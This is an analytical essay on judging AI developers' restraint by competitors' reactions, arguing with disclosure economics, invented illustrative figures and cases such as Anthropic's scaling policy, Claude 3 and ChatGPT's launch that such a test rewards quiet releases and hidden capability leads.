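# How judging AI companies by their competitors' reactions rewards quiet releases

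## Judging an AI company's restraint by how its competitors react

An AI company shows restraint when it holds back from building or releasing a model that it could build or release. Outsiders disagree about how to recognise this. Some compare the model's abilities with those of the best existing models. Others look at how competitors respond, and count a release as restrained if competitors keep to the pace they had already planned. This second test has come up most in arguments about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and some early supporters believed it would stay out of any race.

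A company can leave its rivals undisturbed by building weaker models or by releasing models quietly. A quiet release is one that draws little attention relative to the model's capability, whether or not the company intends this. A release's salience is the amount of attention it gets from competitors, investors, governments or the public.

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability reached so far. The term can refer to public models or to all models, and the public frontier can be lower because a developer may use a model internally for months before customers see it. The internal-public gap is the distance between a developer's best internal model and what the public knows about or can use. Racing means that developers move faster, or spend less on safety, because they fear a rival will get ahead. In 2023 OpenAI, which had forecasters study the effects of launching GPT-4, used the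 term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release causes racing, worse safety standards and a shorter wait for much more powerful AI.

### Why build frontier models at all

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) explains why the company's founders chose to build advanced AI, even though people who fear it could avoid hastening it by not building it. The founders thought the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, where researchers without such systems could not study them. Some safety techniques work only on large models, and researchers need to see how techniques behave as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably come only from working with them.

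Anthropic acknowledged the objection in the same statement, warning that rapid progress could trigger competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. It accepted that its own safety research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also refused to let caution restrict safety researchers to systems far behind the frontier. A promise not to speed up the race is one way to reconcile these positions, because it lets the company study frontier models without causing anyone else to move faster. Without some limit of this kind, a company could justify building almost anything by saying that it was doing so to make the technology safe.

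Anthropic said it generally left its capabilities research unpublished because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about whether to demonstrate frontier abilities. It had also held back the first version of Claude in 2022. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the statement, Andy Matuschak found no discussion of how the company's actions would affect other labs, or of the strong incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and staff would face. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic had stated an aim about the speed of the whole field without explaining what makes other companies speed up.

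### Two criteria and one model

A company that says "We will not advance the frontier" commits to very little until someone defines what counts as advancing it. It is unclear whether the frontier includes unreleased models, or whether a small gain on one test counts. Most importantly, the promise could be about the model's capabilities or about its effect on the industry after release.

A capability-based criterion compares a model's measured abilities with those of the best existing models. A release passes if the model does not outperform them by enough to matter. An effect-based criterion measures how much the company's action speeds up its competitors, however capable the model is. A release passes if competitors reach later levels of ability no sooner than they would have without it.

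Suppose a company builds a model that solves 60% of the problems on a hard test, where the best public model solves 45%. If it launches the model to everyone with a chart of the scores, and two rivals respond by bringing their next releases forward by three months, the launch fails both criteria. If it instead sells the same model to twenty corporate customers under confidentiality agreements and publishes no scores, so that rivals keep to their schedules, it passes the effect-based criterion. It still fails the capability-based criterion, because the model scores 15 points above the best public one. A company can also pass the capability-based criterion and fail the effect-based one, by overselling a model that only equals the best available and frightening its rivals into hurrying.

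The effect-based criterion arguably tracks the harm that people worry about more closely, because a strong model that does not speed up any rival has not contributed to racing. But it is hard to apply, since it depends on how much sooner rivals reach some level of ability than they would have without the release. Observers can eventually learn when rivals reached that level, but they can only estimate when rivals would have reached it otherwise, so every verdict rests partly on a guess. The capability-based criterion needs only test scores, although outsiders cannot get even these if the frontier includes unreleased models.

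### The promise that Anthropic may have made

Anthropic used both kinds of reasoning in its 2023 statement. It said it did not publish capabilities research because of the effect on the rate of progress, which is an effect-based reason. It justified finally deploying Claude by comparing capabilities, saying that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had become smaller. Anthropic did not promise in the statement to stay behind the frontier.

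If Anthropic's leaders made such a promise, they made it in conversation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote that talking to Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had left him believing that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His comment later disappeared from view, but other people's quotations of it survive.

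Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, then described his own conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He had understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only "second-best models". It would catch up only after someone else had released a better model, which would keep it relevant without feeding a race. Gwern thought the early releases fitted this policy, since Claude 2 could take in longer texts than any other decent model but was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

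The rule that Gwern remembered is capability-based in its wording, since it ranks models, but effect-based in its purpose. It constrains only launches, so a company following it could develop models as capable as it liked, as long as it released none that were more capable than its competitors' public models.

In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 family and announced that Opus, the largest model, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". People who had heard of the promise accused Anthropic of breaking it.

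In the company's defence, several commentators thought the gain over GPT-4 was too small to count as meaningful, though at least one leaned the other way after some weeks. Another, judging the launch by its effects, argued that a second company with a comparable product could even slow the field, because investors unsure who will win split their money and each firm expects less pricing power than a monopolist would have. Most respondents to an informal poll did not think the release had increased the risk from AI. The critics replied that this did not address their complaint that the company had said one thing to its backers and done another. They also disagreed among themselves about whether advertising counts as evidence. Under an effect-based criterion it has to count, because competitors and investors react to what a company claims.

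Anthropic staff disputed that there had been a commitment. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that before he joined he had never understood its strategy as a refusal to advance the state of the art. He remembered senior staff talking about thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. He said it was always clear to him that these were general thoughts about strategy, and he attributed the contrary belief to honest miscommunication as the message passed from person to person. One participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had called the belief widespread in 2022. Hubinger, who had seen that employee's words in private, rejected the description.

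Anthropic's 2023 statement and the Claude 3 announcement are public, but the evidence for the promise itself is people's recollections. Two people who each spoke to Amodei came away with much the same rule, so it is unlikely that they imagined it. But Gwern was recalling a talk from about sixteen months earlier, nobody in the dispute produced a written text, and even a critic who described the rule as the company's "vibe" in 2022 granted that it was never a hard public commitment. Explanations range from listeners reading too much into loose talk to Amodei choosing his words to reassure them, and the available accounts are not enough to tell which is right. Some onlookers found the idea naive because they thought no company with billions in investment would keep such a promise for long. Others answered that it had seemed more plausible before ChatGPT set off the commercial boom.

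### What Anthropic's written policy requires

Anthropic's written commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from its own models, first issued in September 2023. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures. As late as 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. A company could keep that commitment while far ahead of its competitors.

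Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced the unconditional commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

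An appendix sets out when competitors' conduct obliges Anthropic to delay. One case applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Version 3.0 gives the example of a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In this case, Anthropic must delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Without a significant lead, it must delay only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, and if its own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies. When rivals keep their progress secret, it is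 even harder for Anthropic to get the "clear evidence" that the first case requires.

The appendix's lead clause makes the amount of restraint Anthropic is obliged to show depend on what its rivals do, whereas an effect-based critic judges Anthropic by how its conduct affects rivals. The clause can look like the effect-based criterion because both involve competitors.

The policy also does not forbid a pause in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) explained that version 3.1, in April, only clarified that the company was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, the company says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, an intention that leaves the decision with the company. A member of staff who had pushed for the rewrite acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*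 that the earlier versions had made it easy to believe that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. The episode resembles the Claude 3 dispute, except that this time there was a text to check. In November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, the company said that it had activated part of the policy. This second-hand account is a weak basis for conclusions about the lead clause.

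### An informal standard

No leading developer appears to profess a rule of staying behind the frontier in 2026. Anthropic's most recent act of restraint was instead a delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November Amodei announced the company had put off pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. He called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and asked for legislation that would include measures to control the pace of development. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause in general release. The difference matters because a pause in release alone limits only what others can use, while a delay in training limits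 what the company itself has.

The effect-based criterion survives mainly as an informal standard. Funders such as Moskovitz have applied it to a company they backed, prospective employees have weighed it before taking a job, and critics raise it when a launch looks like a provocation. They have no agreed way to measure the effect and no one to settle disagreements, and they mix the criterion with other standards. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz recounted an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, gave reasons for doubting the company, including its deals for $500 billion in computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, its new scaling policy, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, among them delaying the Mythos model and supporting export controls. Neither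 list included an estimate of how much any of this had sped up or slowed down another company.

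## Why the criterion rewards a company for going unnoticed

Even if someone could estimate how many days a launch had sped up each rival, the figure would still depend on what the rivals knew. A competitor can respond only to a lead it has noticed, so a large hidden lead can provoke the same response as a small visible one.

A company that wants a good verdict can shrink its lead or hide part of it. Shrinking the lead means giving up products it could have sold and tools its own staff could have used. Hiding part of it may take no more than a plainer announcement and a shorter list of test scores. The company loses something by hiding too, mainly customers and investors, but often less than it would by shrinking its lead.

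### An invented example

The figures here are invented to show how the choice works. Suppose that rivals bring their next releases forward according to this rule:

reaction in days = 10 × lead in months × share of the lead that rivals see

Evaluators call a company restrained if its rivals' reaction is no more than 10 days. The company in question has built a model four months ahead of its rivals' models. An open launch shows them the whole lead and produces a reaction of 40 days, so the company fails the criterion.

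The company can pass by cutting its lead to one month and launching openly, or by keeping all four months and letting rivals see only 25% of the lead. Both give 10 days. Suppose the company loses 100 for each month of lead it gives up and 10 for each tenth of visibility. It then loses 300 if it shows real restraint by giving up three months of lead, but only 75 if it stays quiet by giving up 75% of its visibility.

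| Choice | Lead kept | Share seen | Reaction | Verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open launch | 4 months | 100% | 40 days | Fails | 0 |
| Smaller lead | 1 month | 100% | 10 days | Passes | 300 |
| Some of each | 2 months | 50% | 10 days | Passes | 250 |
| Quiet release | 4 months | 25% | 10 days | Passes | 75 |
| Complete secrecy | 4 months | 0% | 0 days | Passes | 100 |

A compromise in which the company gives up two months of lead costs it 200 and lets it show rivals half of what remains, which saves only 25 compared with the quiet release. In this model, combining restraint with quiet always costs more than the cheaper of the two alone, so a company responding to the criterion has no reason to combine them. Complete secrecy costs 100 however large the lead is, because a lead that nobody sees produces no reaction. A completely secret company can therefore add months of lead without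 moving any closer to failing the criterion.

If the company loses more than 40 for each tenth of visibility it gives up, it loses more than 300 by hiding three quarters of its lead, and it does better to give up three months of the lead instead. For any lead above one month, this threshold is 10 times the number of months, so a company eight months ahead would still prefer quiet until it lost 80 per tenth. The criterion therefore pushes hardest towards concealment in the companies that are furthest ahead, whose restraint matters most.

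Nobody has measured such a rule for AI companies, and real reactions are unlikely to be so regular. Some informed opinion supports the idea that reaction grows with the lead. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum essay written after that launch, argued that Claude 3 was too close to existing models to make OpenAI change its plans. The essay predicted that if the model had been as good as whatever OpenAI intended to release by January 2025, OpenAI would have moved more of its future resources into capabilities research and tried to hire away Anthropic employees who knew how the model worked. This is one person's judgement from outside both companies, and it assumes that OpenAI would have known how good the model was.

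### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a more general form of this problem, in which an employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The scores capture basic skills but largely miss curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. A teacher paid by score will spend more time on basic skills and less on the rest, so a bonus affects how people divide their time as well as how hard they work.

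In their model the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as this expression:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of extra unmeasured effort rises. Suppose a little more drilling in basic skills is worth 10, a little more teaching of higher skills is worth 20, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6. The expression is then 10 − 12 = −2, so a bonus for test scores does more harm than good.

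Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a more extreme result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without care. The best contract then pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. The proof assumes the builder will do some good work without a bonus.

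The funders, recruits and critics who apply the effect-based criterion are in the employer's position, although they reward the company with money, labour and praise instead of a contract. They can roughly observe whether rivals speed up, but they cannot easily observe how strong a model the company has built. If they reward the company only when rivals don't speed up, they should expect it to avoid provoking rivals in whatever way is easiest.

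The comparison is inexact, because test preparation and creative teaching compete for the same hours, whereas releasing quietly does not take time away from restraint. A footnote in the same article is closer to the case. In it, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an agent who can manipulate the performance measure itself, and conclude that if manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weigh that waste against the honest work the reward encourages. Another footnote mentions a crude real example, in which a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to statewide tests to improve her own rating. A quiet release is much milder, since it breaks no rule and deceives nobody outright, but it also improves the measure without improving what the measure stands for.

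Someone who worries only about racing can object that rivals' reactions are the thing they care about, not a stand-in for something else. If rivals keep to their schedules, the evaluators have what they asked for, and the company has provided it for 75 instead of 300. This is a good argument, but it requires that the reaction the evaluators measure is the one that occurs, and that they have no other reason to care how capable the model is. Few of the people who applied the criterion to Anthropic would accept the second condition, since they worried about racing because they feared what very capable models might do. If a developer cannot control its model, keeping rivals unaware of the model doesn't make it safer.

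### Why silence normally looks bad

A company with a strong model usually wants people to know about it, and economic theory suggests why staying silent should be difficult. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six.

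Buyers therefore assume the worst that is consistent with what a seller has told them, so he does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the fullest box discloses first. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the seller with the next fullest box discloses too, and so on until only the seller with an empty box stays silent. Grossman showed that this happens even with a single seller who faces no competition and will never meet his customers again, when he would have the most reason to mislead them.

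Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman who earns a commission can report or conceal each piece of data he has about his product, but cannot misreport any. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when data is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and treats any missing data as very bad news, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

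Benchmark scores fit this theory fairly well. A customer with access to a model can rerun many of the tests, and buyers know that developers test their models before release. If a developer launched a model without scores, customers would suspect that the scores were poor. Vaguer claims fit less well. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can check easily, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too imprecise to verify. A developer's claim that its model is the most useful assistant for office work is closer to the doctor's boast.

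### How a cost keeps silence alive

Unravelling depends on disclosure being free, but in 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled disclosure with a cost. Zhu's university lecture slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, describe this cost as the harm that follows when competitors or others use what a firm reveals. The cost is the same whatever the news is. Traders then cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or is withholding good news to avoid the cost.

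Suppose a firm's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and investors pay a silent firm the average quality of all silent firms. If disclosure is free, nearly every firm discloses, for the same reason as in the apple example. If disclosure costs 15, firms below 30 stay silent. Investors value the silent firms at 15 on average, and a firm of quality exactly 30 would also receive 30 − 15 = 15 by disclosing, so it is indifferent. Investors therefore no longer take silence as a sign of the lowest possible quality.

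The effect-based criterion adds a similar reason to withhold results. A company that publishes strong results risks alarming its rivals and losing its reputation for restraint, and it avoids that risk by saying less. Unlike Verrecchia's disclosure cost, this risk falls mainly on the best news, because mediocre results don't alarm rivals.

Suppose, in the same invented case, that disclosure carries no penalty up to a quality of 60 and a penalty of 80 above it. Investors now value silent firms at about 49. Firms below 49 stay silent because they would look worse if they spoke, and firms above 60 stay silent because the penalty is too high. Only firms between 49 and 60 disclose, so an outsider cannot tell whether a silent firm is among the weakest or the strongest. A penalty of 40 would have no effect, because firms of high quality would still gain more from being recognised than they would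 lose. They would disclose, and the remaining firms' silence would unravel as before. A criterion with only mild consequences may therefore not change what companies publish.

Rivals also interpret a company's silence, and their interpretation matters more for racing than investors' does. A company that hopes to pass the effect-based criterion wants rivals to think its lead is small. But rivals who reasoned like Grossman's buyers would conclude that a silent company probably has a large lead, the opposite of what customers assume. They would reason that a company with a small lead could reassure them by proving it. Staying quiet would then fail, because rivals would naturally interpret it in the most alarming way.

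Rivals reason this way only if they know there is something to hide. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the receiver of a message is unsure about the facts and about whether the sender knows them, so the unravelling result no longer holds. A silent witness may be hiding something or may not remember. Rivals are in a similar position when they don't know whether a developer has a stronger model that it uses only internally. The less they know about the gap between the developer's internal and public models, the more easily they can take its silence to mean it has nothing to report.

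Companies also have reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to anyone's approval. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms competing on a two-stage project. Neither knows whether the first stage can be solved, and each pays to keep trying. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and claim a reward, but its rival may then use the solution to begin the second stage. A firm that conceals the solution can work on the second stage alone, at the risk that the rival also solves the first stage and takes half of the reward.

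Song and Zhao found a single symmetric pattern of behaviour. A firm that succeeds early discloses, because its rival will not give up for a long time and the reward is worth securing. A firm that succeeds later conceals, hoping its rival will soon give up. They noted that players in another recent model do the opposite, withholding at first and disclosing once a result has matured, so the timing depends on the assumptions.

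In this model, a firm hides its success to win. Its rival, unaware of the success, becomes more doubtful about the project and closer to leaving it. An evaluator who judged the successful firm by its rival's reaction would find no acceleration, perhaps even a slowdown, and would have to call the firm restrained. Real AI developers differ in that none of the leading companies seems likely to abandon large models because it has not heard of a rival's success. But the model does show that a competitor can stay calm while another firm is trying to beat it.

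### A ranking that credits secrecy

People who applied the effect-based criterion to Anthropic sometimes made the credit for secrecy explicit. In a 2023 online discussion of the company's *Core views*, one commenter argued that Anthropic deserved credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, when it could have gained investment and attention by doing so. Another participant replied that OpenAI employees might have known about Claude anyway, a possibility taken up in "Whether quiet releases slow competitors down". The first commenter answered with a ranking of what a developer can do, from best to worst, judged by how much it speeds up AI development:

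1. building nothing;
2. building something and keeping it completely secret;
3. building something that competitors learn about;
4. building something and generating public hype with demonstrations;
5. building something with hype and releasing it to users and customers.

The order suits the question, because at each step more people learn more about the model and the pressure on rivals probably grows. The commenter wanted readers to keep the differences in mind and to hold OpenAI responsible for the ChatGPT boom it had set off.

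Only the first step, however, depends on what the company has built. From the second step down, "something" may be a modest model or the most powerful in existence, and the rank is the same. A company with a secret model eight months ahead of everyone ranks above a company that lets its competitors hear about a model one month ahead. The invented formula gives the same result, since a lead multiplied by zero visibility is zero. A company at the bottom of the ranking could rise three places by changing only its publicity and access, without training a weaker model.

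The commenter did not claim that secrecy was good in itself, and agreed that people could reasonably question whether anyone should be building the most advanced models at all. Another person in the discussion wanted to give groups credit for acting against their incentives, but did not want to praise a company for avoiding the worst or second-worst option when the one it chose would have looked blameworthy on its own. Ranking companies by speed makes that mistake easy, because every company except the one ranked last looks better than some other company.

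### Reactions that nobody outside sees

In practice, outside evaluators see only the public part of rivals' reactions, such as an earlier launch date, a hurried demonstration, a statement from a chief executive, or perhaps an internal memo that a journalist obtains. They do not see internal changes, such as a research director moving twenty people to a new project.

The essay on Claude 3 shows how much of a competitor's reaction outsiders can miss. Its author asked where OpenAI would find the time if it brought a release forward by three months. OpenAI would want to beat Claude 3, so it was unlikely to shorten the main training or the later stage in which human feedback shapes the model's behaviour. It might shorten product testing or red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Outsiders could notice the early release but would struggle to learn which of these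 had been cut. The author was confident that outsiders would have heard if OpenAI had reassigned its existing safety teams, but wrote "Who knows!" about computing power and staff that OpenAI had not yet allocated.

A quiet release makes this worse, because rivals are likely to respond quietly too. When a launch gets wide press coverage, a rival's customers and investors want to know how it will respond, so it has reason to answer in public. When a rival learns of a model privately, for instance from a shared customer, nobody is asking. It can change its plans without telling anyone, and may prefer to, since an announcement would draw attention to a competitor that few people have noticed.

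Suppose the company in the invented example keeps its four-month lead but hides half of it, and evaluators see only half of its rivals' reaction. The rivals speed up by 10 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 days, twice the limit, but evaluators count only 10 days and the company passes. It loses 50 by giving up five tenths of its visibility, a third less than it would have lost if evaluators had seen the whole reaction.

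Observers can also overcount reactions to loud launches. If a rival releases a model two weeks after a famous launch, they may treat it as a reply, although the rival may have set the date months before. It is also hard to separate the effects of several launches. According to the Claude 3 essay, test results for Google's Gemini Ultra had appeared before Claude 3, so only the abilities Gemini lacked could count towards Claude's effect. Evaluators who overcount reactions to loud launches and undercount reactions to quiet ones will conclude that quiet releases provoke fewer reactions, even when they don't.

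### The pull of publicity

Despite all this, AI companies publicise most of their models, often loudly. They need customers to hear about their products, researchers to want to work for them, and investors to see proof of progress. *Empirical Assessment of Voluntary Disclosure Theory*, a study of how much companies choose to disclose, predicted that a firm discloses more the more sensitive it is to outsiders' perceptions. Developers that have to keep raising money to pay for computing power are very sensitive to them. The Claude 3 essay likewise said the release brought Anthropic resources, partly at the expense of OpenAI's profit margins and partly through a higher valuation.

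These rewards determine how much a company loses for each tenth of visibility it gives up. A company about to raise money might lose 60 per tenth instead of 10, in which case a quiet release would cost it 450, while real restraint would still cost 300. The company can also ignore the criterion. If a bad verdict would cost it 150, in lost goodwill and a few disappointed recruits, it will launch openly and accept the verdict. At 10 per tenth, the same company would choose a quiet release, which would cost it only 75. The criterion changes a company's behaviour only when a bad verdict would cost it more than the cheapest way of passing.

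So the criterion influences a company's choice between a quiet and a publicized release but seldom decides it. It probably matters most to a company that was undecided anyway, or to one that sells mainly to businesses it can approach privately and so loses little by avoiding the press. It also matters more if the company can show investors and large customers the test results in confidence while keeping them from rivals. A company that depends on consumer subscriptions probably wants publicity much more than it wants to look restrained. Publicity is also part of the reward for many of the people whose incentives Matuschak found missing from Anthropic's statement.

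### Quiet companies that mean it

A company may also be quiet because it believes that hype speeds up the race and does not want to add to it. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 for not publishing its capabilities research. Such a company meets the effect-based criterion in the way its supporters intended. It may even be shrinking its lead without saying much about it. People sometimes behave well without a reward, like the builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example who does decent work without a bonus.

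The criterion cannot distinguish this company from one that hides its lead in order to pass, because both leave rivals undisturbed and both may give the same explanation. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, proposed judging the signals that AI developers send about their good conduct partly by how fakeable they are, meaning how easily a developer can send them without doing what they stand for. Quiet is easy to fake, since a company can be quiet about a model of any strength. A more expensive signal would be more convincing, but Rosenstock warned that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success.

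Rosenstock also cautioned against reading every signal as a deliberate strategy, because a company may send one without intending anything by it, and anyone who questions it ends up accusing the company of bad faith. For example, a release can be quiet because the marketing team was small, a customer insisted on confidentiality, or the developer was worried about misuse. Rivals' reactions don't show whether the company also limited its capabilities, which would help to identify the right explanation.

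## Launches announced quietly

The easiest way to make a release quieter is to say less about it. The model is just as strong and the same customers can use it, but competitors, journalists and investors have fewer reasons to pay attention.

### Ways to downplay a launch

The usual ways to make a launch quieter include labelling it a preview, choosing a small increase in version number, describing the model in modest words, publishing few comparisons with competitors' models, and skipping a launch event. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, its system card called the model its "largest and most knowledgeable" yet (OpenAI, 2025), but the company labelled the release a research preview and chose a number only half a step above GPT-4. Neither choice proves that OpenAI wanted less attention, since a company may pick a small number because it thinks the improvement is small.

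Modest wording mostly affects journalists, who have little time to judge a model for themselves, and through them the public and politicians. Without an event, journalists have nothing to film. A minor version number affects customers and investors, who may take "4.5" for an update that can wait. The "research preview" label lowers users' expectations, signals to corporate buyers that the product may change, and gives the company an excuse if the model embarrasses it. Leaving out benchmark comparisons matters most to specialists, such as rivals' engineers and officials who follow AI capabilities, because they then have to run the tests themselves. A late or missing system card affects the same people (see "Capability results kept from the public").

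Rivals' engineers are the hardest audience to keep uninformed, because they can buy access to a model and test it the day it goes on sale, unless the company limits who may use it. A quiet launch therefore probably affects a rival mainly by reducing the pressure from its own customers and investors. This is an inference, and there is little evidence on the separate steps. The closest thing to a test is a forecasting exercise that OpenAI ran before it launched GPT-4.

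### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, has a short section on acceleration. In it, OpenAI said it was concerned about how developing and deploying systems like GPT-4 could affect AI research as a whole. It defined acceleration risk to include racing, the consequences of racing, and the spread of bad norms. A footnote quoted OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI gave acceleration risk as one reason it spent six months (eight in some copies of the document) on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch.

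OpenAI then recruited forecasters to predict how changing the launch's timing, communication strategy and method of commercialization would affect what OpenAI called concrete indicators of acceleration risk. It chose them for their track records in forecasting competitions, so they were not necessarily experts in AI. According to OpenAI, they predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and communicating more quietly than OpenAI had for GPT-3.

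OpenAI immediately qualified the advice about quiet communication, saying it had learned from recent deployments that this can have a limited effect on acceleration risk, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". Both statements can be true, because a quieter launch could reduce racing compared with a louder launch of the same model and still leave most of it in place.

In a separate evaluation of international stability, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's most likely effect was to increase demand for competitors' products in other countries. It also listed conditions that could speed this up, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, unwritten know-how passing between scientists, and existing export control agreements. This demand would be hard to restrain with a modest announcement, because people who have seen what a chatbot can do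 will want one regardless of how it was announced.

The section is less than a page long, and OpenAI left out almost everything a reader would need to check the forecasts, including the number of forecasters, the questions they answered, the indicators and the probabilities. It reported that a quieter announcement and a later launch both helped but not by how much, so either could have mattered ten times as much as the other. It also did not report what the forecasters thought of different methods of commercialization.

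Even with the full data, the predictions would be hard to score, because every comparison included a launch that never took place. OpenAI called its approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. But the predictions were inconvenient for a company with a product ready to sell, so OpenAI had little reason to invent or exaggerate them.

It is unclear what OpenAI did with the advice. It had been revising GPT-4 and its launch plan since early August 2022, about seven months before the release, but it did not say whether the forecasts had lengthened that period or when the forecasters' "further six months" was meant to start. It gave a reason to doubt that quiet communication would work, but no reason for declining a longer delay, if it did decline one.

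If any developer has published a comparable study since, it has not become well known. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) ended with a list of areas for further work, including users' emotional reliance on the model, economic impacts, and dangerous abilities such as self-improvement and scheming. The list did not include the effect of launches on competitors.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it was almost certainly one of the deployments that led the company to doubt quiet communication. In the announcement, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, an earlier model, and offered it free during a "research preview" to collect feedback. The post contained no benchmark scores but had a long list of limitations, beginning with the model's tendency to write plausible but wrong answers. OpenAI had made ChatGPT by further training a model from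 its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its main training in early 2022 and which customers were already using.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was just as modest on social media, where he called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations and "very much a research release". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the posts.

Much of this modesty seems to have been sincere. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, told Heaven for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the company "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". People at OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of two-year-old technology. Willison also quoted a *Forbes* report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, and returned to it only when those tools failed to catch on among its own staff. According to Business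 Insider, Greg Brockman, a co-founder, later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an extract from a third-anniversary article, describes OpenAI managers telling staff not to frame ChatGPT's release as a product launch. Some employees worried that the company was rushing out something unfinished, but Altman went ahead, partly because he hoped to beat a competitor to market. An outsider who took the modest announcement as a sign of restraint would have been wrong about at least one of his motives.

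The launch was so quiet that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Willison (2023) quoted an account of a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but Brockman announced a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported that, by some estimates, the service had 100 million users by January.

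Competitors reacted within weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the *New York Times*, reported that Google had issued a "code red" about launching AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms. Google had helped invent some of the technology behind ChatGPT, but in the preceding years it had mostly announced or demonstrated models without letting the public use the full product. A plan to launch sooner and check less is close to what OpenAI would, two months later, define as acceleration risk. The reports describe only a proposal and do not show how many of Google's reviews became shorter.

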